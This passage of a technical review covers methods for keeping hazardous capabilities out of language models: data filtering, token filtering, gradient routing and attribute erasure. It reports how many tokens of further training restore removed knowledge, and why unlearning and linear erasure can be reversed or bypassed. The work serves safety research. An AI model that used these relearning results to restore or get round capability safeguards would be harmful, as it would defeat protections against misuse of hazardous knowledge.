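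The filtered models also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over ten times as much as models treated with the best post-training methods could resist. One of those methods, circuit breaking, changes a model's internal vectors for unwanted text so that they no longer resemble the originals. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' knowledge.

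The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They answered questions about a paper well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied its abstract, which suggests they lacked knowledge but not the skill of using it. But the researchers designed these questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the questions tested reading comprehension more than skill in biology.

Other teams have had less success removing toxic text from training data, which sometimes made it easier to prompt models into producing such text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for dispositions, which don't require such knowledge. They don't say whether it would work for skills. If models learn skills from many documents written for other purposes, as Ruis and colleagues found for simple mathematics,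 skills may be as hard to filter out as dispositions.

### Leaving out single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards each text as a whole, even if only two sentences of an article about farming concern disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while leaving biology in, as a harmless test of whether filtering could exclude a hazardous field but keep a useful one closely related to it.

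The researchers labeled medical tokens in a sample of text using patterns of activity inside Google's Gemma 2 model that correspond to medical subjects, then trained a small classifier on the labels to find such tokens. They compared two ways of withholding the tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads them but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

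Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the slowdown is 100-fold. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal, and both figures grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the largest model needs only about 900 times as much computing power as the smallest if training data grows in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments.

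The largest token-filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams. A judge model rated their answers to common health questions about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in biology fell slightly, while scores in subjects further from medicine stayed about the same.

These results depend on a good classifier. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A more basic problem is that the classifier detects text about medicine, whereas the aim is to remove text that makes the model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the two can differ. For example, a page about statistics may contain no medical terms and still help a model judge a clinical trial.

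They also measured how much further training on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone RMU, while one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over circuit breaking, so these ratios vary with the set-up.

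### Confining a capability to its own weights

Filtering does not protect against unwanted text that the classifier misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to provide some protection. It reserves part of the network for the unwanted material, steers what the model learns from that material into that part, and deletes the part after training.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three groups of training text differently.

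| Training text | Weights the model uses to read it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training the model on wanted text without the reserved weights prepares it for their removal. The unlabelled group contains text that the classifier can't label confidently. Unwanted text in this group can change any weight, but once the reserved weights have started to specialise, they respond to it most strongly and store most of what the model learns from it.

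Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted capability. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on less than 1 million tokens of it. Larger models leaked less, although the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

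They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology than models trained on filtered data. The price was about 5–6% more computing power. The researchers also measured the relearning cost, as the number of biology tokens that brought each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

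| How the model lost biology | Biology tokens to relearn it (millions) |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

SGTM was therefore about as hard to reverse as filtering, and both were far harder to reverse than RMU. SGTM was slightly harder to reverse than the lighter filter, but this may partly reflect SGTM's slightly worse general performance. In the later stages of relearning, SGTM behaved much like a lightly filtered model whose training had stopped early, when its general performance matched SGTM's.

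*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each MLP gets a large core and one small module per sensitive subject. During training, the labels on the data determine which modules are active and which weights are updated. Afterwards the developer can switch each module on or off, so four modules give 16 versions of a model from one training run. The developer could then give a vetted virology laboratory access to the virology module and switch it off for other users.

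Roland and colleagues used GRAM to make modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code in a model with 800 million parameters. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the removal held up well under further training. A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small set of matrices for each subject, did equally well in this test. GRAM did better than the simpler method when half the data had no labels, and when several modules were active together.

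GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model on virology and recovered less of that gap with further training. In absolute terms, however, they were still better at the removed subject than smaller models.

### Withholding one skill at a time

All these experiments withheld whole subjects or a language. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) instead withheld training for individual skills and some facts. They used chess, the board game Othello, text strings that describe molecules, nested brackets and web text.

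Their main method is target thinning. A target is a token that the model is trained to predict. Target thinning keeps a fraction f of the targets that belong to a skill and ignores the rest, but leaves all the text in the model's input. In the chess experiments, each token is a move, and the skill is answering a check, an attack on the king that the player must deal with at once. About 7% of positions are checks. With f = 0, the players' answers to checks stay in the input, but the model is not trained to predict them.

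A model that has missed some training might play worse in check only because it is worse at chess overall. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models at equal background loss, meaning the same prediction error on everything except the withheld targets. If two models predict ordinary moves equally well and one does worse in check, the difference comes from the missing targets. Dropping the same proportion of targets at random didn't delay the skill.

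They scored a model by the probability it gave to legal replies, compared with moves that would leave the king under attack. At equal background loss, the odds of a legal reply in a given position follow a simple formula:

odds with fraction f = f · (odds with all targets) + (1 − f) · (odds with no targets)

Suppose the odds in favor of legal replies are 20 to 1 when the model trains on all the targets and 1 to 1 when it trains on none. Keeping a tenth of the targets then gives odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 to 1. Legal replies get 74% of the probability, compared with 95% with all the targets and 50% with none. The odds with no targets measure what the model learns about the skill from the rest of the data.

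The formula closely predicted the behaviour of the thinned chess models. It also worked fairly well for 7-billion-parameter models that kept 30% of the targets naming a country's capital. It was much less accurate for the other skills until Marosi and Antal fitted extra parameters.

### Models that never saw a check

Because target thinning leaves the replies in the text, a model might still learn something from them. To rule this out, Marosi and Antal also trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs, about 9% of all games. They then gave these models the first check from unseen games.

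The models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies to check in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models and 29% for random choice. This measure ignores illegal moves, so it overstates how well the models could answer a check. They gave legal replies only 45–52% of the total probability, while fully trained models gave them 85–91%.

A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves. One move is legal only in the first position and the other only in the second, because the illegal move leaves the king under attack. A model that prefers the same move in both positions therefore fails in one of them. The models preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. Fully trained models did so in 93–97% of pairs.

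The models had thus partly learned to answer a check without seeing one. They probably learned this from positions where a careless move would expose the king, because players avoid such moves even in games without checks. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on these positions, the contribution of the remaining data fell by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% when they withheld random groups of positions. A model can derive a skill from related skills, much as it can derive a fact from related facts.

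The result was different for molecular strings. In SMILES, the notation used, a pair of matching digits marks the two atoms that join to close a ring, so C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms. A model that had not been trained to predict closing digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 and usually wrote another atom instead. Two training steps after the closing digits returned as targets, the probability was 0.36, which shows that a model can score almost zero on a skill and still be close to acquiring it.

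### The cost of teaching the skill later

Marosi and Antal measured how many tokens a model needs to reach a fixed level of skill once its targets return, as a share of the tokens a new model of the same size needs. For the chess models at their most advanced, the share was 0.10–0.78%, excluding 50 preparatory steps that involve none of the returned targets. Including those steps raises it to 3.1–7.5%.

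To test whether a well-trained model is simply quick to learn anything, Marosi and Antal invented a control rule in which a fixed scrambling replaces every reply to a check with another move. The scrambled rule is as regular as the true one, and new models learned the two about equally fast. Models already trained to play needed 2.4–16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one.

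The most advanced of the smallest chess models learned the true rule with about 0.8% of the tokens a new model needed, and the scrambled rule with about 10%. Roughly, then, its general ability to learn quickly reduced the tokens needed by a factor of ten, and its existing knowledge of real chess reduced them by a further factor of about 13.

The cost also fell as models improved. The table shows it at three points during training, as a percentage of what a new model needs, excluding the preparatory steps.

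| Withheld skill or fact | Parameters | Early (%) | Middle (%) | Late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a check | 9.7 million | 24.0 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| Answering a check | 24 million | 11.3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Answering a check | 64 million | 10.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Capitals, first run | 7 billion | 15.2 | 11.0 | 1.8 |
| Capitals, second run | 7 billion | 22.3 | 12.3 | 1.1 |

A model's score on the withheld skill was a poor predictor of how much training it would need to learn that skill. Among models that all scored near the bottom, comparing two scores identified the one that needed less training only 53% of the time. A better predictor, right 85% of the time, was how well a normally trained model with the same background loss would perform the skill. When that model's log-odds were one unit higher, teaching the skill took about a tenth as much training in chess and web text, and a quarter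 as much for molecules. A developer who tests only the withheld skill could therefore badly misjudge how easily someone could add it.

The models needed few tokens to recover the capitals because they had still read all the sentences about capitals, and so had often seen Paris near France. When Marosi and Antal scrambled which capital belongs to which country, the late model needed 12 times as many tokens. A fact that no other text supports, such as a stranger's phone number, would presumably also take many tokens, though they didn't test one.

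### Unlearned or never taught

Marosi and Antal also compared models that had never learned a skill with models that had learned and then lost it. They removed the skill by gradient ascent, by a method modelled on RMU, or by continuing to train without the skill's targets until it faded. Starting from the same level, chess models that had never learned to answer a check needed 5–20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had lost it needed to relearn it. For closing rings, the ratio was 4–11.

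For subject–verb agreement in web text, the figure was only 0.8–2.7. Neither removal method tried on this skill had reduced it to the level of a model that never learned it, so the comparison is harder to interpret.

In chess, unlearning by gradient ascent was especially easy to reverse. When ordinary training resumed, still without any targets from checks, the unlearned models recovered most of the skill within 12 steps, while the models that had never learned it hardly changed. Deeb and Roger found a similar recovery for facts after retraining on other facts, and the chess result extends their finding to a skill.

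### A wider gap that costs less to close

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones on medicine, but that closing the gap takes fewer tokens relative to their original training. Marosi and Antal's results explain how both can be true. The gap is measured against an unfiltered model, which keeps improving at the withheld skill. As the chess models progressed, the odds of a legal reply rose fivefold with full training but only 1.5-fold without training targets from checks. The same progress gave the models more of what they would need to learn the skill later. Similarly, a student who studies only biology for years falls further behind classmates who also study medicine, but would need less and less time to learn it.

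In GRAM's results, larger models recovered less under further training, which seems to conflict with Marosi and Antal's finding. Both findings can hold, because Roland and colleagues measured recovery against an unfiltered model, which also improves with size, while Marosi and Antal measured the data needed to reach a fixed level.

The biology models of O'Brien and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this pattern. Marosi and Antal note that the 300 million tokens those models resisted were only 0.055% of their pretraining tokens. In their own experiment, they restored a filtered programming language, Rust, using up to 13% of the model's training tokens. But only about 0.2% of that text, roughly a million tokens, was Rust, while O'Brien and colleagues used text entirely about the removed subject. The biology models therefore withstood a much larger amount of relevant text. One likely reason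 is that Rust has much in common with other programming languages, whereas other text does little to teach specialised facts about viruses.

Needing few tokens to relearn a subject also matters less if those tokens are hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to restoring hazardous knowledge to be getting good data, and point to the high cost of making WMDP. *DETER* (2026) instead explores pretraining on the data that would otherwise be withheld, in a way that makes the model harder to train on that subject later.

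### Procedures or bodies of knowledge

Most of this evidence concerns bodies of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models' answers to questions, and the SGTM and GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text. Rathi and Radford did both. A model may predict medical text badly because it lacks the vocabulary, which a user could supply. Some of the medical exam questions require reasoning about a patient, but a model that doesn't know the terms would fail them even if it could reason.

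Answering a check and closing a ring are procedures, and Marosi and Antal tested them on new positions and new molecules. But each test requires only a single move or digit, which is far simpler than planning a synthesis. Even a skill as small as answering a check has separate parts. Training on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block, raised the probability of a legal reply to them from 57% to 90%. When blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of making it fell slightly, from 39% to 35%.

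The Rust experiment comes closest to withholding a skill of practical size. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the Rust text from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They also asked both models to write short functions. The filtered model's code compiled into a runnable program 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model's.

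When the filtered model was trained again on unfiltered text, it relearned programming vocabulary long before it relearned how to program. Three-quarters of the gap in predicting terms had closed after 40 million tokens. After 63 million, only 17% of the model's functions compiled, no better than at the start, and it took 500 million tokens to reach 37%. A measure based on predicting text would have greatly overstated how much of the skill had returned. This was a single run, and even the unfiltered model programmed poorly, with its functions passing their tests only about 7% of the time. Still, the result suggests that estimates based on loss may understate how much training a model needs to relearn a procedure.

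A filter can also fail because the texts it keeps teach the procedure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit capabilities closely tied to useful ones, as in computer security, and whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. The chess models whose training data contained no checks are a small, harmless example of such emergence.

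### Filtering in production

Developers have published few details about their own filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several companies mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. In 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it used a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful information, such as material about weapons of mass destruction.

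The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the developers of the language model Beam filtered out duplicate passages, sexual and similarly unsuitable content, and sensitive personal data. They plan to add filters for individual harms later. Apart from the one for duplicates, these filters target kinds of content, not capabilities. GRAM remains a research method, and Roland and colleagues say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

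Filtering out hazardous training data is more established in models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Later training on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's hazardous capabilities, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is unclear how much the filtering had reduced them.

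## Why erasing an attribute says little about removing a capability

Attribute erasure comes with a proof, but that proof is little evidence that a model has lost a capability. Developers might still hope to use it that way, because filtering and unlearning come with no proof that the capability is gone. For example, a developer might label texts as chemistry or not, erase that label from the model's representations with LEACE, and conclude that the model can no longer do chemistry. The term "concept erasure" encourages this mistake, because *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses it for removing attributes, while *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses it for removing knowledge from a model's weights.

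A serious argument also supports the hope. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues point out that a model can use an attribute only if its internal vectors carry information about it. If no predictor in some class can recover the attribute from those vectors, and the class is rich enough compared with the model, the model can't use the attribute either. Linear predictors aren't rich enough, because a transformer isn't linear. Even with a rich enough class, the argument shows only that the model can't use the attribute, not that it has lost a particular capability.

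### The argument in premises

1. An erasure guarantee covers one labelled variable, one distribution of inputs, one place in the model and one class of predictors.
2. A capability is a property of the model's whole computation. It means succeeding on new instances of an open class of tasks, by any route the model can find.
3. A label such as "this text is chemistry" marks a topic. It doesn't mark the ability to do chemistry.
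4. So a model can satisfy the guarantee completely and still have the capability.

The guarantee that an attribute has been erased is no evidence that a capability has been damaged. Erasure may still damage one, but anyone who claims it has needs to test the capability itself.

When a model multiplies two long numbers, it writes down partial results and reads them back, so the same information enters the model again at new tokens. An eraser fitted to the vectors of the question may not match the vectors of these written steps, leaving the model another route to the answer.

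Identifying a topic also doesn't require having a related ability, and vice versa. A program that only counts words can separate chemistry texts from others, though it can't balance an equation. A student can balance an equation by counting atoms on each side, without being told the exercise is chemistry.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, report a case in which removing information about a text's language did not remove a model's ability to reason. They were testing whether language models reason separately from the language they are reading. For each of several languages, they averaged the vectors of the last token of many questions. They then found the directions in which these averages differ and subtracted the component along those directions in the middle layers.

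After the language label was erased, average accuracy on school mathematics problems in 11 languages rose slightly for all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points (the largest gain was from 44.7% to 48.2%). Accuracy should have collapsed if the label "this is Thai" were the ability to do mathematics in Thai.

The label did affect which language the models answered in. Removing it in the upper layers made them answer in English, so Zhao and colleagues put it back there in their main experiments. They checked the removal by plotting the vectors and by seeing which language the models answered in, so a probe might still have found traces of the label.

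### A skill that linear erasure leaves alone

An artificial example shows that the gap remains even if the label is the correct answer to the task. Let A and B be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The task is to output their product. The representation is X = (A, B), and the label to erase is Z = AB. Since A² is always 1,

Cov(A, AB) = E[A²B] − E[A]·E[AB] = E[B] − 0 = 0

and the same holds for B. The representation therefore linearly guards the product before anyone edits it. In LEACE's formula, Q projects onto the columns of W · Cov(X, Z). These are all zero, so Q is zero and r(x) = x. The erasure is complete by the theorem's standard, and it has changed nothing.

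Yet a network with one hidden layer computes the product exactly:

h₁ = max(0, A + B), h₂ = max(0, −A − B), output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +1 |

A network could memorise the four cases for two signs, so multiplying them is hardly a skill. But with 50 signs there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and a hidden layer of 50 units is still enough to compute the product, because the product depends only on how many signs are negative.

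Somewhat stronger erasers don't help either. The product of all 50 signs gives no information about any 49 of them, so the two classes have the same means, the same covariances, and the same average for every product of up to 49 coordinates. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that when classes agree on all such averages up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N has a lower convex loss than a constant predictor. So for any fixed degree, there is a task whose answer an eraser of that degree would leave untouched.

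A network may never learn a function that it could compute, and training often fails when that function is a product of many signs. Quirke and Belrose's experiments are more informative about what training does. They removed class information from sets of labelled images and then trained networks to classify the edited images. The table gives the area under the learning curve for one standard set of small photographs, so a lower number means faster learning. Quadratic erasure equalises the covariances of the classes as well as their means.

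| Network | Original images | After LEACE | After quadratic erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning in every network, but the networks still learned to classify the images, and it barely affected the modern ConvNeXt. Quadratic erasure made ConvNeXt's task much easier, because it transforms each class differently and so leaves a pattern in the images that a strong enough network can learn to detect. These image classifiers were trained from scratch on erased data, so the results are not direct evidence about editing a trained language model. But they show that a network can still learn to give an answer after the linear information about it has been removed from the data.

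### Erasing the answer at the right layer

One could object that the product example applies the eraser in the wrong place. At the hidden layer the answer is linearly available, so LEACE has something to remove. It moves (2, 0) to (1.5, −0.5), (0, 2) to (−0.5, 1.5) and (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output h₁ + h₂ − 1 is then zero for every input, so the network has lost the skill.

LEACE can therefore disable a skill. But one more hidden layer could compute the product again, because h₁ and h₂ still differ by 2 when the product is +1 and are equal when it is −1. To prevent this, the developer would have to erase the product at every layer up to the final output.

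The result also depends on the inputs. Suppose someone uses the network only on cases where A is +1. The two remaining points are (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and a newly fitted linear predictor separates them perfectly. The guarantee for the original mix of inputs doesn't extend to this subset.

The larger difficulty is choosing the label, Z. Erasing the answer requires a correct answer for every training example, coded as a variable with a manageable number of values. That works for the sign of a product. But a programming task has infinitely many correct programs, and a synthesis plan can be sound in several ways, so nobody knows what Z should be for such capabilities.

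### Erasing something the skill needs

Another approach is to erase an attribute that the skill uses. This can work, but if many tasks use the attribute, erasing it is a poor way to remove just one of them. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from every layer, the models became far worse at predicting text. They would surely have become worse at writing essays too, along with nearly everything else.

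*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this side effect in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then tries to rebuild them, so several features have to share directions. The researchers placed an unwanted feature and a wanted one in opposite directions along one axis. Applying LEACE to the unwanted feature reduced its detection score from 0.853 to 0.502, where guessing scores 0.5, but also raised the error on the wanted feature from 0.020 to 0.044.

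Geometry sets a limit on how far a cleverer linear edit could avoid this. If the two directions have cosine ρ, an edit that removes one and keeps the other exactly must be able to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

That is about 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. When the directions are identical or exactly opposite, no such edit exists. It is uncertain how often trained models share directions this closely. When Samanta and colleagues let their network learn its own directions, the two features ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs, and in 48% when the features occurred together in the data as rarely as the design allowed.

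They also kept the representation fixed and trained the network to suppress the unwanted feature in its output. This did not harm the wanted feature, but it only hid the unwanted one, and a very small adjustment brought the unwanted feature's detection score back to about 0.82. When training could also change the representation, the same adjustment no longer worked and a linear probe did hardly better than chance, though more flexible predictors still found some of the information.

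### Nonlinear erasers

An eraser that guards against every possible predictor would remove the product of A and B, but it would also remove other information. The pair (A, B) holds two bits, and any code that is independent of the product can keep only one of them, for example by keeping A and dropping B. Every harmless task that needs both signs would then fail along with the unwanted one.

Even this clean exchange may be impossible with real text. The theorem behind the nonlinear eraser of Simai and colleagues doesn't cover an attribute that is entangled with the rest of the content. The label "this text is chemistry" is very entangled, because a text's topic depends on the substances, reactions and quantities it mentions.

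Even perfect nonlinear erasure would guarantee only that no predictor, linear or nonlinear, could recover one label at one place in the model, for one distribution of inputs. Later layers could still collect the erased information from other tokens, and the label would still mark a topic rather than a capability.

### Removing what a chess model knows about attacked squares

Of the experiments covered here, Marosi and Antal's comes closest to testing whether removing a representation keeps a model from having a skill. They started with chess models that had never trained on replies to check. Information about which squares the opponent attacks is already of some use to such models, and answering a check seems to build on exactly this information.

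Marosi and Antal located the information by swapping parts of the model's vectors between positions. They settled on eight directions in one layer, at the token where the model predicts a move. To measure how strongly the information drives king moves to a square s, they used

log p(king to s | s is safe) − log p(king to s | s is attacked)

They then replaced the component along the eight directions with its average, at every token, which removed 50–64% of this difference. Removing eight random directions removed far less of it. They kept the edit in place while training the models on replies to check, and counted how many tokens it took until legal replies got 60% of the probability.

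Compared with removing random directions, removing the relevant ones raised this cost by 2.9%, on average over 24 checkpoints from eight training runs.

The models therefore learned the skill with almost as little training, even without much of the representation that seemed most relevant to it. The third to a half of the effect that survived the edit may have been enough, or training may have built the same information elsewhere in the network. Another of their experiments makes the second explanation believable. When only a single layer in the upper half of the network could change, the models still learned to answer checks, using 2.2 to 7.0 times as many tokens as when every layer could change. That is still a small fraction of what a new model needs, so training can apparently build the skill in many parts of the network.

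The result has limits. The edit was incomplete and came with no guarantee, so a thorough erasure might have impaired the models more. The models had at most 24 million parameters, and the skill takes a single move. The experiment also measured how easily a model acquires a skill it was never taught, which may differ from how badly an edit hurts a skill it already has. Still, the result rules out, at least for these models, the assumption that weakening the representation a skill appears to use must make the skill hard to learn.

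### One method, two targets

Atil and colleagues applied the same method to dangerous knowledge (measured with WMDP) and to toxicity, which is a disposition. They argue that unlearning needs different objectives for different purposes, much as developers already use different training for following instructions and for refusing requests.

To remove dangerous knowledge, they modified RMU to penalise the angle between vectors instead of the distance, on the theory that direction matters more than length.

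This kind of loss hardly reduced toxic output, so they designed another one for toxicity. At each of several layers they trained a linear probe to tell toxic text from other text, which gives a direction wᵢ for layer i. If hᵢ is the vector of the text's last token at that layer, the loss is

L_forget = E[Σᵢ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²], on toxic texts

This loss is smallest when the vectors of toxic texts have no component along the toxicity directions. The directions at different layers mostly had cosines below 0.5, so a single direction would not have worked for the whole model. Applying this loss at nine layers reduced toxic output by 6–24%, compared with 2–3% for the knowledge loss.

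The table shows a combined score, which multiplies success at forgetting by how much general knowledge the model kept beyond guessing. Higher is better.

| Model | Knowledge: untouched | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new loss | Toxicity: untouched | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
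| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The results on dangerous knowledge are mixed. The new loss did best on three models and scored zero on Llama, presumably because the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. An existing variant, Adaptive RMU, had the best score on Llama, 0.32, and scored zero on Mistral. The other gains look small beside the 0.27 to 0.30 that models score before unlearning. On toxicity, the new loss scored best on all four models, but by a large margin only on Llama.

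Like attribute erasure, the toxicity loss uses a labelled attribute and linear probes, but it changes the weights and offers no guarantee. Suppressing the attribute did change what models wrote. However, this was a change in disposition, and the models may well still be able to write toxic text. Atil and colleagues cite an earlier study in which preference training made a model less toxic by bypassing the relevant directions without removing them.

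It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the probe directions. In tests on Llama, the toxicity loss did little when applied at only one or two layers, and worked better at three or more. RMU normally acts on a single layer's vectors, which may partly explain its failure on toxicity. The study covered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two targets, neither tested as a procedural skill, so it supports only the modest conclusion that a method's success on one target is a poor guide to its success on another, even within the same model.

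### What success on one target implies for the others

There are six possible inferences between attributes, facts and capabilities, and none of them is safe without further evidence. Some are worse than others.

Erasing gender might stop a model from stating anyone's gender while the eraser is applied, but it can't remove only Marie Curie's. Deleting the fact of Curie's gender implies even less about gender in other people's biographies.

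For the reasons above, successfully erasing an attribute implies little about whether a capability has been removed. The absence of a capability also tells us nothing about whether an attribute has been erased, since a probe can often recover some information about gender even from an untrained network, which has essentially no capabilities.

Inferences between removing facts and removing capabilities are sometimes sound, because deleting facts can remove a skill that depends on them, as long as neither the model nor the user can restore those facts. Even so, Barez and colleagues consider the limits of unlearning much more severe for controlling capabilities than for removing data.

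Removing a model's ability to reason would stop it from deriving a deleted fact from its premises. However, the Gemma model that failed every reasoning task kept nearly all its MMLU accuracy, which suggests that removing reasoning would not remove facts the model simply remembers.
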